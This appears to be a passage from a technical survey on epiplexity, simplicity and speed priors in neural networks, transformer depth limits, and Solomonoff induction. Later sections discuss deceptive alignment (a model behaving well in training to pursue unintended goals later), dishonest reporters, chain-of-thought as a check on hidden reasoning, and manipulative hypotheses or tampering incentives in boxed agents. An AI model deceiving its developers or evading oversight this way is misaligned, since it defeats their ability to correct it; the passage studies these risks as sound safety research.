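### Order and hidden causes

Finzi and colleagues address the puzzle about order by proving that time-bounded entropy can depend on the order of prediction. Let f be a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, and let x be a random n-bit string. The total time-bounded entropy is higher when predicting f(x) and then x than when predicting x and then f(x), by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

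They also trained networks on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, which a simple procedure can compute from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format had higher entropy and, at larger compute budgets, higher epiplexity. After further training, both networks did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was considerably better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that a harder order can teach more, though the evidence is limited because the advantage appeared on only one of the two tests.

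A third experiment resembles the murder mystery. A program draws random transition probabilities for eight symbols, then uses them to generate a 512-symbol sequence. The network sees the sequence and the probabilities for all but h symbols. When h is between 1 and 7, the network must look up some probabilities and estimate the others from the sequence. Its final loss showed that it did both, and its estimated epiplexity was higher than when it saw all the probabilities or none. The generating program never estimates anything, so the network had learned a procedure that the program doesn't contain.

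### Choosing training data

Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity will help people choose training data, because a network may be able to reuse learned structure on tasks it wasn't trained for. They used requential coding to compare web text, chess games and small images at a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random. This ranking matches the common observation that training on text transfers more widely than training on images, but with only three datasets, many other explanations are possible.

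For larger datasets, they use published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With unlimited computing, the prequential estimate for a dataset of 𝒟 tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) · D_0^β · 𝒟^(1 − β),

where D_0 and β are fitted constants. For β = 0.28, a typical value for text, ten times as much data gives about 5.2 times as much epiplexity. A smaller β means that the loss falls more slowly and, for large datasets, that the estimate is higher. The formula thus treats slow learning as evidence of more structure, although it could also mean that the network is poorly suited to the data.

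They also reanalyzed the ADO method, which favors the parts of a training set where the loss is falling fastest. In 1.3-billion-parameter language models, ADO had produced better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling. They found that its training data also had higher estimated epiplexity.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to maximize epiplexity. Two of them also worked on the original paper, so this isn't an independent test. They first trained separate models on the five largest parts of the Pile, the text collection used in the ADO experiments. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on other tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), but there were only five data points.

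They also found that a model trained only on the largest part of the Pile beat ADO. Results on the Pile therefore can't show which selection methods are good, which weakens the earlier evidence from ADO. Their own method, EpiSelect, predicts which source of text would add most to the area under the loss curve and samples more from it. On a more balanced collection, models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tasks with EpiSelect, compared with 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% with ordinary sampling. With 124 million parameters, the averages were 39.5% with EpiSelect and 39.4% with ADO, a difference well within the variation between runs.

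A second method, EpiGen, trains one copy of GPT-2 to write text for another copy, the learner. The reward is how much each new batch improves the learner's predictions of all the text generated so far. The table compares this reward with others. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and lower perplexity means better prediction of real web text.

| Extra training for GPT-2 | Average GLUE score | Perplexity |
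|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 24.7 |
| Text from an unchanged generator | 76.0 | 26.6 |
| Generator rewarded for epiplexity | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| Generator rewarded for progress on the current batch only | 76.3 | 29.0 |
| Generator rewarded for predictable text | 75.9 | 32.9 |

Training on synthetic text of any kind produced three quarters of the gain in the GLUE score, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between generators are small compared with the variation between runs. Their reward did keep the text from degenerating, whereas rewarding predictability made it highly repetitive and rewarding progress on the current batch alone pushed it toward noise. Both of their methods maximize a proxy for epiplexity, and they leave open whether this also maximizes epiplexity.

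### A score to train on directly

Prequential and requential estimates are too slow to compute for every batch during training. In *Compositional Objectives* (September 2026), Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian tested a faster approximation that Zhang and Levin had proposed earlier that year. The three work at a company and did not co-write the original paper.

The method trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into 192 numbers. A fixed random network computes its own features of the image, and a linear map, fitted anew for each batch, predicts the encoder's output from those features. The encoder learns to increase the score

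½ Σ_j log(1 + η s_j²),

where the s_j are the singular values of the map, which measure its strength in different directions, and η is a constant. If η = 1 and the squares add up to 4, concentrating everything in one direction gives 1.16 bits, while spreading it equally over four gives 2. The score therefore favors representations that use many directions equally.

This doesn't guarantee that the directions contain anything useful. Vivekananda and colleagues construct two representations with the same score, one that allows perfect classification and one that allows only guessing. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, a linear classifier using the encoder's output was right 3.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 7.0% when they gave the fixed network partly masked images instead of whole ones. They also tried a different score, which rewards the encoder for output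 that the fixed network can predict. Using this score removed 84% of the prediction error on new images, compared with 19% for the original score with masked images, but accuracy was only 3.3%.

These accuracies are very low for ImageNet and come from two short training runs per method. The counterexample doesn't depend on them, but it applies to the approximation, which measures the strength of a linear map, not the length of a program. Finzi and colleagues similarly caution that epiplexity itself measures how much structure a model has learned, and that this structure may not be relevant to a particular task.

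## Whether trained neural networks favour short programs or fast ones

Many functions usually fit the same training data, and a neural network learns one of them. Researchers often say that networks favour simple functions, which can mean three things. A network may favour functions with short descriptions, as the Solomonoff prior does. It may favour functions that are quick to compute, as a speed prior does. Or its architecture may be unable to compute slow functions, in which case its failure to learn them isn't evidence of a preference.

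We can separate these claims using two functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Suppose function A has a 100-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps, and function B has a 105-bit program that runs for 2^10. A has the lower K, but B has the lower Kt (115, compared with 120 for A). If a network could compute both and usually learned A, that would be evidence that it favours short programs. If it usually learned B, running time would seem to matter too. If it couldn't compute A, learning B wouldn't be evidence for either claim. A real test would need larger differences, because a change of universal machine could easily shift either length by more than five bits.

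### Random networks and Boolean functions

The best-known experiments address an easier question. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such lists.

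They drew up to 10 billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common had a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10^−39.

They also estimated the complexity of each list with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the method behind gzip. All the common functions had low complexity. This fits a bound similar to the coding theorem,

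P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b),

where K̃ is the estimated complexity and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound doesn't imply that some functions are much more common than others. It implies only that if some are, they must be simple.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias helps trained networks generalize. They used the same 128-bit lists and a ten-layer network whose bias they could weaken by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They estimated the bias from 100 million random sets of weights. Then they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until each made no errors, and tested them on the other 64.

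The networks with the weaker bias made considerably more errors on simple target functions, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 examples, and choosing one of them at random does no better than guessing.

The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. With the narrowest distribution of initial weights, the probability of a single function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. With the widest distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, so random networks mostly computed complex ones.

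Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the probability of each complexity in random networks by a measure of how well functions of that complexity fit the data. These predictions worked well, so much of the bias seems to come from the architecture and initial weights rather than the training algorithm. The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for small images, using a different measure of complexity.

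None of this evidence separates a preference for short programs from a preference for fast ones. A low Lempel–Ziv complexity, like a small gzip file, implies a low K^t as well as a low K. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the size of its smallest Boolean expression, a measure that counts operations. With seven inputs, no function has to be slow to compute, because a 128-bit table can store every output.

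None of the functions that random networks commonly computed combined a short program with high Lempel–Ziv complexity. Such functions would have been evidence that the networks favour low K itself. Their absence is weak evidence, though, because each function's list of outputs is only 128 bits long, and even a program for the digits of pi might not be much shorter than that.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any probability distribution favors short descriptions in some language, because we can give each item a code whose length is the logarithm of 1 over its probability. The claim that networks favor simple functions is therefore substantive only if we choose the measure of simplicity independently of the distribution. A philosophical critique, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), adds that any actual predictor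 corresponds to a computable measure of description length, so it can't exactly follow K, which is uncomputable.

Some short, fast functions are hard to learn, so neither program length nor running time is enough to predict what a network will learn. A parity function, for example, outputs 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Specifying which ten of 100 input bits matter takes about 44 bits, and computing the answer takes about ten steps. But on random inputs, knowing any nine of the ten bits doesn't help predict the answer, so training can't find the function one piece at a time. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes this lack of simpler intermediate patterns as the main obstacle. It also cites work showing that transformers' bias toward simplicity can be so strong that they fail to learn from some noisy datasets.

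### What small weights favor

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. Two theorems suggest that small weights favour either short programs or fast ones, depending on whether the network can reuse its layers.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly until they decide to stop. The weights are multiples of a fixed number δ. If a function f has complexity K(f), the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

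‖θ‖^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log K(f),

where ‖θ‖^p is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. If every nonzero weight is as small as possible, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights, which is about 50,000 for a function of a million bits. The logarithm appears because a weight's position in the network carries information too.

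The formula doesn't include the number of times the block runs, so small weights in a looped network favour short programs, however slow they are.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, obtained a different result for residual networks, whose layers each have their own weights and run once. In these networks, a certain weighted sum of the weights tracks the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function. The match is loose, since minimizing this sum guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the optimal size.

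Suppose a function applies a simple rule 1,000 times and has no shortcut. A looped network can store the rule once, along with a counter. An ordinary network needs a copy of the rule for every step, so a long computation takes more weights. Keeping the weights small in an ordinary network therefore favors functions that need few operations. Jacot notes that small circuits are a worse guide than short programs mainly for functions whose running time is much greater than their description length.

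Neither theorem shows what training does. Musat's theorem is about the smallest possible weights, which training may not find. Musat also shows that drawing each weight independently at random doesn't reproduce the preference for short programs. As the networks get larger, either hardly any have small weights or hardly any produce output. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether practical training methods minimize the quantity in Jacot's theorem, and whether networks favor all short programs or only functions that smaller networks can compute.

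### How many steps a transformer can take

A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token goes through the same fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all positions in the text in parallel. The total work in a pass can grow with the square of the text's length, but the number of consecutive steps stays the same. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) states the formal result that a single pass through a transformer computes only functions in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute when majority-vote gates are allowed.

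Suppose we rearrange five cards n times and want to know their final order. The rule is short, and following the cards takes only about n steps. But theorists widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit can find the final order for every n, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, a single transformer pass can't solve P-complete problems either, including predicting Rule 110. Nobody has proved either conjecture.

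So the architecture excludes functions that need too many operations in sequence, not those that simply need many operations. The card example is easy for an ordinary computer, while a transformer can carry out billions of operations if they can run in parallel.

A transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform about 100,000 consecutive layers of computation. The table shows what these steps add for an input of length n.

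| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only functions in TC⁰ |
| About log n | only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | everything a machine with finitely many states can, including the final order of the cards |
| Polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | anything a Turing machine can |

The second and third rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result about P, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes the one about Turing machines. The exact statements depend on assumptions about numerical precision.

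Repeating layers also gives a transformer more steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) cites a result that a transformer whose depth grows as log n can do everything in the third row without writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought allows, in the same number of iterations.

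These results show which functions some choice of weights can compute, but not that training will find those weights. They still help explain some failures that might look like a preference for fast functions. For example, the networks trained on cellular automata could predict several steps ahead only by writing out the rows in between.

A standard transformer gains nothing by finishing a computation early within a single forward pass, because it runs every layer anyway. If it still favours quick computations, a likely reason is that they need fewer weights to be set correctly.

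### Networks trained to imitate the Solomonoff prior

Networks can be trained to favour short programs, whatever they favour by default. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. They proved that this training method converges to Solomonoff's predictor. In their experiments, larger networks did better, and large transformers trained this way also performed well on other prediction tasks.

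Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the programs had a time limit, so the training data came from a distribution closer to the time-bounded Q^t than to M. The networks also had limited computing time for each prediction, so they can't match Q^t on every sequence if one-way functions exist.

The training data can't fully explain the networks' success. For any finite set of training sequences, many functions fit them perfectly but do badly on new ones. When a network does well on new sequences, its architecture or training method must already have favored suitable functions. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore suggest studying how closely untrained networks resemble universal predictors. They also cite two successors from 2026. Cowsik and colleagues train the program generator alongside the predictor, and Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate the shortest two-part description of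 its data.

### Reasoning models and Levin's search

A model that writes a chain of thought can spend more time on harder problems, so its architecture no longer fixes its running time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, analyze such models by comparing them with Levin's search. They consider tasks where a program can check any proposed answer, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

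Levin's search can solve these tasks without learning anything, but it is slower than the best solver by a factor of about 2^l, where l is the solver's length in bits. Training can reduce this factor by making useful solvers shorter to describe, as stored solutions do in Schmidhuber's solver. Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up satisfies

log(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the number of bits of information that the training data D contain about the solution h. Each of these bits can thus double the speed of the search.

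This reverses the usual reason for preferring simple data. The logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, so a very simple process leaves little to learn. They also argue that if there is no penalty on time, a model can find every answer by brute force without learning. A high benchmark score could therefore come from either knowledge or a great deal of search, and we have to measure the time taken to know which.

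With a further assumption about how much information long texts share, they derive how the speed-up grows with n training tokens:

log(speed-up) = T^β − βT/n^(1−β),

where T is the length of the solution's chain of thought and β is between 0 and 1. For β = 0.5 and T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the speed-up is 50 bits after 10,000 training tokens and 95 after a million, but never more than 100. They regard this as an explanation for the power laws that researchers observe in reasoning models. It depends on the assumption about shared information, and other explanations may predict similar curves.

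Two papers from 2026 adapt Kt to language models. *The Value of a Prompt* adds the logarithm of a model's thinking time to the description length of an answer, and measures a prompt's value by how much information it provides on this scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* scores programs. It replaces a program's length with the number of bits needed to encode it using a language model's probabilities, then adds the logarithm of its running time.

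This makes sense as a measure of search time, because a search guided by the model would try likely programs first. But it doesn't follow that reasoning models divide their time as Levin's algorithm does, or that training makes them favour fast solutions. To show either, we would have to compare solutions of different lengths and running times, as with functions A and B.

### Speed penalties and deceptive models

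AI safety researchers became interested in speed priors because of a possible failure called deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers didn't intend, but behaves well during training because it expects good behavior to help it pursue those goals later. Some researchers, including Evan Hubinger, worried that a preference for short programs might favor such models, since a general search procedure with a simple goal could have a very short description and still work out that it should behave well.

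A penalty on computation might have the opposite effect. An honest model only has to compute how to do the task, while a deceptive one also has to compute that doing the task serves its own goal, and perhaps check whether it is still in training. If this takes extra computation on every input, the fastest model that does the task well should be honest.

Hubinger made a similar argument about getting a model to report what it knows. An honest reporter can read the answer from the model's internal representation, while a dishonest one might have to simulate what a human would believe. But if the model's concepts are very different from human ones, translating its knowledge could take longer than simulating the human, and a speed penalty would favour the dishonest reporter.

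The argument also depends on whether the penalty applies to circuit size or circuit depth. Suppose an honest model's circuit has 10,000 gates and deception adds 500, increasing its size by 5%. If the extra gates work in parallel with the rest, depth may hardly change, so a penalty on depth would have little effect.

Running time can be measured as a maximum or an average over inputs. Suppose the task takes 100 steps on 90% of inputs and 1,000 on the others, for an average of 190. A deceptive model could spend 50 extra steps only on the easy inputs. Its maximum would still be 1,000, but its average would rise to 235. Paul Colognese concluded for this reason that penalising average time is safer. The penalty may still fail if the model can store the results of its deceptive reasoning and reuse them on later inputs.

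Hubinger also raised a more basic objection. If a model has to handle many different tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a suitable algorithm each time. The penalty then makes the search fast, but it doesn't apply to what the search looks for. Trying short programs first is an easy way to search, so the fast outer model could end up running the kind of short program that the penalty was supposed to avoid. Hubinger sketched a proof that if deceptive solutions exist for some task, we can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The proof sketch doesn't establish how often this would happen in practice.

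There is little direct evidence either way. The case for speed penalties consists mostly of informal arguments and toy models, and it is unclear how to apply these penalties to large networks without making them less capable. Jacot's theorem gives some reason to think ordinary networks already favour small circuits, but it does not address whether small circuits are honest.

The limit on consecutive steps may be more useful for safety than a preference for speed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses circuit depth to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing anything. If a deceptive plan needed more steps than fit into one pass, the model would have to write part of its reasoning as text, which people could inspect. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) supports the claim that the model would have to reason in text. When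 a chain of thought raises a model's accuracy above what any shallow computation could reach, no shallow computation can produce the chain, so its tokens must build on one another. But a short plan might fit into a single pass, and the text might be hard to interpret. Looped models would weaken the safeguard further, since they can take many more steps without writing anything.

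## Whether an ideal reasoner should penalize computation time

What neural networks favor doesn't settle what a reasoner ought to favor. A reasoner that penalizes a slow hypothesis gives it a lower probability. This differs from budgeting computation, where the reasoner leaves the probability alone but doesn't spend the time to work out what the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose a forecaster has two hypotheses about the next bit. The fast one has probability 0.1 and predicts a 1 with probability 0.99. The slow one has probability 0.9, but its prediction takes a month to compute and the forecast is due today. A forecaster who keeps these probabilities but budgets computation time might treat the missing prediction as a coin toss, which gives 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.55. A forecaster who divides the slow hypothesis's probability by a million and renormalizes gets about 0.99. The second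 forecaster is far more confident, even though both have computed the same predictions.

People have defended four positions: no penalty at all, a penalty because the world itself runs on limited resources, a penalty only as a concession to our own limits, and a penalty as protection against hypotheses that manipulate the predictions.

### Cost and truth

Solomonoff's prior M has no explicit time penalty, and neither does Bennett's inference from deep objects, which allows a history of any length if it shortens the description enough. The best argument for leaving time out is that how long a calculation takes us depends on our computers, which have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true. A climate model that takes a year to run on today's computers and a day on the next generation's doesn't become more likely to be true when the new computers arrive. *Solomonoff induction*, a critique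 by Tom Sterkenburg, quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Schervish was talking about what is computable at all, but the point applies equally to running time.

This argument works against any penalty that rests only on our own computing limits. It doesn't show that M is the right prior, because nature isn't obviously restricted to short programs either. A defender of M can answer that the weights of infinitely many programs must have a finite sum, so all sufficiently long programs must have small weights. Once the weights fall with length, nothing requires an extra reduction for slow programs. But the finite sum doesn't show that the weight should halve with every additional bit. *Solomonoff induction* argues that M predicts reliably because it gives every computable source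 some weight, and that the preference for short programs may add nothing to the explanation.

### A world computed with limited resources

Schmidhuber argues for penalizing slow hypotheses because whoever computes our universe probably has limited resources. Unlike an argument from our own limits, this would justify giving slow hypotheses a lower probability, since it gives a reason why they are less often true.

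The argument assumes that someone computes the universe and that their resources are limited, but we have no independent evidence for either assumption. Even if both are true, limited resources alone don't imply that the probability falls in inverse proportion to running time.

A reasoner who uses M also doesn't have to decide in advance whether Schmidhuber is right. Suppose we measure a predictor's loss on each bit as log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. *Solomonoff induction* proves that if a mixture gives some predictor an initial weight w, the mixture's total loss on any sequence, however long, exceeds that predictor's by at most log(1/w). The speed prior S_Kt is computable, so M includes it. If describing S_Kt takes 1,000 bits, M loses at most about 1,000 bits more than S_Kt does.

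S_Kt has no similar protection if Schmidhuber is wrong. On a halting table with n entries, M's total loss is of the order of log n, while S_Kt's is n up to logarithmic factors. This favors M on long sequences. But someone already confident that the universe runs on a limited computer might consider 1,000 bits a lot to lose before M catches up.

### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Quantum mechanics has a fairly short description but seems to be slow to compute on a classical machine. Known general methods for simulating N entangled particles take about 2^N steps, so a logarithmic penalty on computation time adds about N bits. On a quantum machine, the same simulation might take N³ steps, so the penalty is only 3 log N bits. For 300 particles, the penalty falls from 300 bits to about 25.

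Penalizing computation time can reverse a prediction. Suppose physicists have tested quantum mechanics on up to 50 entangled particles and are about to test it on 300. A rival theory agrees with quantum mechanics up to 50 particles, then replaces it with something easy to compute. Both fit the existing data, but the rival takes 100 more bits to describe, so M favors quantum mechanics by a factor of 2^100.

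When S_Kt predicts the new experiment on a classical machine, it adds 300 bits for quantum mechanics and 150 for the rival, 100 for the rival's longer description and 50 for simulating the earlier experiments. It therefore favors the rival by a factor of 2^150. On a quantum machine, it favors quantum mechanics by a factor of about 2^92. Two reasoners with the same evidence and the same rule would confidently predict opposite results if one used a classical machine and the other a quantum machine.

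Running the experiment would settle this disagreement. If each run favored quantum mechanics by one bit, 150 runs would cancel the rival's advantage on the classical machine. But someone could propose a new rival in which quantum mechanics fails above 300 particles, and the same disagreement would return for a test on 1,000.

A penalty like this seems hard to justify as a norm of reason, which should presumably prescribe the same beliefs to everyone with the same evidence. Program length also depends on the machine, as a defender can point out, so every prior of this kind needs some choice of language. But changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, whereas the difference in the quantum penalty grows with N.

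Another reply, to choose a quantum machine because physics is quantum, relies on a fact people discovered by experiment. So the choice can't be part of the standard by which they should have judged quantum mechanics before they had that evidence.

A better reply is to average the two priors. If each gets half the weight, the average gives every sequence at least half the probability that either prior gives it, so its total loss is at most one bit more than the better prior's. But it is unclear where to stop adding machines, since someone could describe one that does in one step what a quantum computer does in 2^t steps, and then a faster one. If we include them all, with less weight for those that take longer to describe, the penalty for a slow hypothesis is at most the number of bits needed to describe a machine that runs it quickly. The prior then depends much less on the choice of machine,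 but it also loses most of the time penalty.

This dependence on the choice of machine weakens Schmidhuber's argument less, because his argument treats the machine as an unknown fact about the world. On that view, large working quantum computers would be evidence that the universe runs on a quantum machine. The dependence doesn't weaken the argument from budgeting, because someone who owns a quantum computer should plan their calculations differently from someone who doesn't.

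### Whether the ideal has to be computable

Solomonoff accepted that nobody can compute M, but wrote in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, reasoners limit running time only because they can't compute M, and a long running time doesn't make a hypothesis less likely.

The best argument for M as the standard relies on Sterkenburg's distinction between two meanings of "universal". A universal method can be reliable, meaning that it does well whatever process generates the data, or optimal, meaning that it does nearly as well as any other available method, whatever the data. We have to assume that nature is computable to call M reliable in general, but only that the available methods are computable to call it optimal. M includes every computable predictor, so by the result on mixtures none of them can ever beat it by more than a constant.

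The obvious objection is that M itself isn't an available method. Hilary Putnam raised this kind of difficulty in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam argued that a universal method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

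Like Filan and colleagues' argument against fast versions of S_Kt, the proof uses an adversarial sequence, in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. For example, Laplace's rule of succession, one of the rules in Carnap's family, predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits, k of them 1s. If we write a 0 at each tie, the sequence is 010101…, and the rule never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. A better rule would learn this sequence, but the same construction produces another computable sequence that that rule fails to learn.

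We can approximate M from below, but this isn't a way out, because *Solomonoff induction* explains that we can't do the same for its predictions, which are ratios of two values of M. Suppose we could. We could then write 1s until we knew that M gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, write a 0 instead, and repeat. Each wait must end, because if we wrote 1s forever, the sequence would be computable and M's probability for the next 1 would approach 1. The sequence we produce is also computable, so M's probability for the correct next bit should approach 1. Yet M gives each 0 we write a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

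We can compute M's predictions only in the limit. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but any estimate may be worse than the one before. Letting prediction methods consult the halting table doesn't solve the problem, because Putnam's construction then works for those methods too. *Solomonoff induction* concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

Putnam's proof shows that the two conditions conflict, but it doesn't establish which one an ideal reasoner has to meet. M does not meet the computability condition. S_Kt is computable, so it must fail to learn some computable sequence. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), any predictor that matches M's error bound for all computable sources must be uncomputable.

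The requirement that an ideal reasoner be computable is a weak argument for speed priors. The best method that Filan and colleagues found for computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, so nobody can use it on long sequences. A usable ideal would need more than computability, and it isn't clear why an ideal that doesn't have to be usable should be computable. Computability also doesn't require a time penalty, since Laplace's rule is computable without one.

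### Approximating an ideal that nobody can use

M's defenders usually answer that we can approximate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply undermines their answer to another objection, that M depends on the choice of universal machine. They answer that objection by pointing out that any two versions of M almost surely come to agree as the data grow. The proof requires both versions to assign probability zero to the same events.

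Computable approximations don't have to meet this condition. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, but another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. As a crude example, let p give half its weight to a sequence of all zeros and half to fair coin flips, and let q contain only coin flips. After 20 zeros, p gives the next bit about one chance in two million of being a 1. Under q, the chance is one half after any number of zeros.

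Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalizes the example. If p assigns positive probability to an event to which q assigns probability zero, then p also assigns positive probability to the two moving toward maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data. We could allow only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which is the kind of assumption M was meant to avoid.

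Speed priors have a similar problem, because they are computable and depend on the machine. Their loss bounds reduce the problem for sources that are easy to compute, since versions of S_Kt on different ordinary machines all predict such a source nearly as well as someone who knows it. For harder sources, there is no general guarantee that these versions will ever agree.

Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only calculating tools. On this view, a reasoner could hold M as their actual probabilities and estimate them with any convenient program, just as people estimate pi. Neth replies that it is unclear whether any physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior, since such an agent can probably represent and act on only a computable one.

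This reply doesn't rule out using M as a standard for judging one's estimates, but the comparison with pi fails for another reason. We can calculate ten digits of pi and prove that they are right, but there is no general method for determining how close an estimate is to M's prediction. *Solomonoff induction* adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Advising people to approximate M then amounts to little more than advising them to consider many hypotheses. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) discusses the suggestion that M could still guide the design of powerful computable predictors, but concludes that mathematics has limited power to analyze such algorithms.

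So treating limits on time as a concession correctly separates what is true from what we have time to work out, but M is little help in deciding how to use that time. How long to compute depends on the stakes. If a better forecast would save $10 on average and computing costs $1 an hour, it is worth up to ten hours. If it would save $10,000, it is worth up to 10,000 hours. A speed prior penalizes each doubling of running time by one bit, whatever the forecast is for.

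Levin's search gives a good reason to treat one extra bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of running time when we are looking for a program and can check whether it works. This argument supports a way of allocating computation, but it gives no reason to believe that a faster program is more likely to be true. We can therefore try programs in order of length plus log time, then weight the ones that fit the data by length alone.

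### Hypotheses that manipulate the predictor

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry about M. Some short programs simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that reasoners elsewhere use M, and that part of their universe serves as the output of a program that M includes. They could produce accurate predictions until their program had gained a lot of weight, then change the output when doing so would influence an important decision.

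Such a program could be shorter than the correct one. Suppose the laws of the two universes take equally many bits to describe. The correct program must also locate the reasoner's data in our universe, which might take 300 bits. The other universe's inhabitants can concentrate on reasoners who are about to make important decisions. If there are 2^100 such reasoners, specifying one takes 100 bits. If their program needs another 50 bits to say where to read its output, the total is 150 bits, and it has 2^150 times the weight of the correct program. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

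A time penalty might help because the inhabitants have to make their predictions inside a simulation, which is slower than running their prediction method directly. But if the simulation is 10^30 times slower, S_Kt penalizes it by only about 100 bits, which is less than the inhabitants' advantage in the example. The correct hypothesis may also be slow, since it has to simulate our own universe.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a much heavier penalty against a related kind of bad hypothesis. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It chooses actions to maximize only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. The operator has entered all the rewards by then, so the agent has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world.

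The agent could still learn the wrong model of its reward. For example, it might learn a model in which the reward is whatever the computer's memory contains after the episode. This model fits the data as well as the correct one as long as nobody changes the memory, but an agent that plans with it would have a reason to get someone outside to change the memory.

In the first version of the design, a model's prior decreases with the size of its program and is multiplied by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is a limit on the average number of steps per episode. Each extra step multiplies the prior by β, so the penalty depends on the running time itself, not just its logarithm.

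A random draw at the end of each episode is meant to slow the bad models. It determines whether the operator receives a drug that erases their memory of the episode. A model that simulates the outside world before producing the reward has to guess the result of the draw. Cohen and colleagues assume that every wrong guess wastes at least some fixed number of steps. If the two results are equally likely and each wrong guess wastes 40 steps, the model loses at least 20 steps per episode on average. With β = 0.001, this divides its prior by 10^60, enough to outweigh a description up to 199 bits shorter.

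Cohen and colleagues prove that if β is small enough, the agent almost surely reaches a point after which it never plans with such a model. The proof also assumes, among other things, that a model which behaves differently at different times requires a longer program. There is no bound on how many episodes come before that point, and a single harmful one among them could be a disaster.

The penalty applies to steps per episode because Cohen's agent plans with its single most probable model and is supposed to run forever. S_Kt penalizes total running time, so the weight of every program that never stops tends to zero. A mixture of programs can still predict well in that case, but Cohen's agent needs the true model to keep a positive prior.

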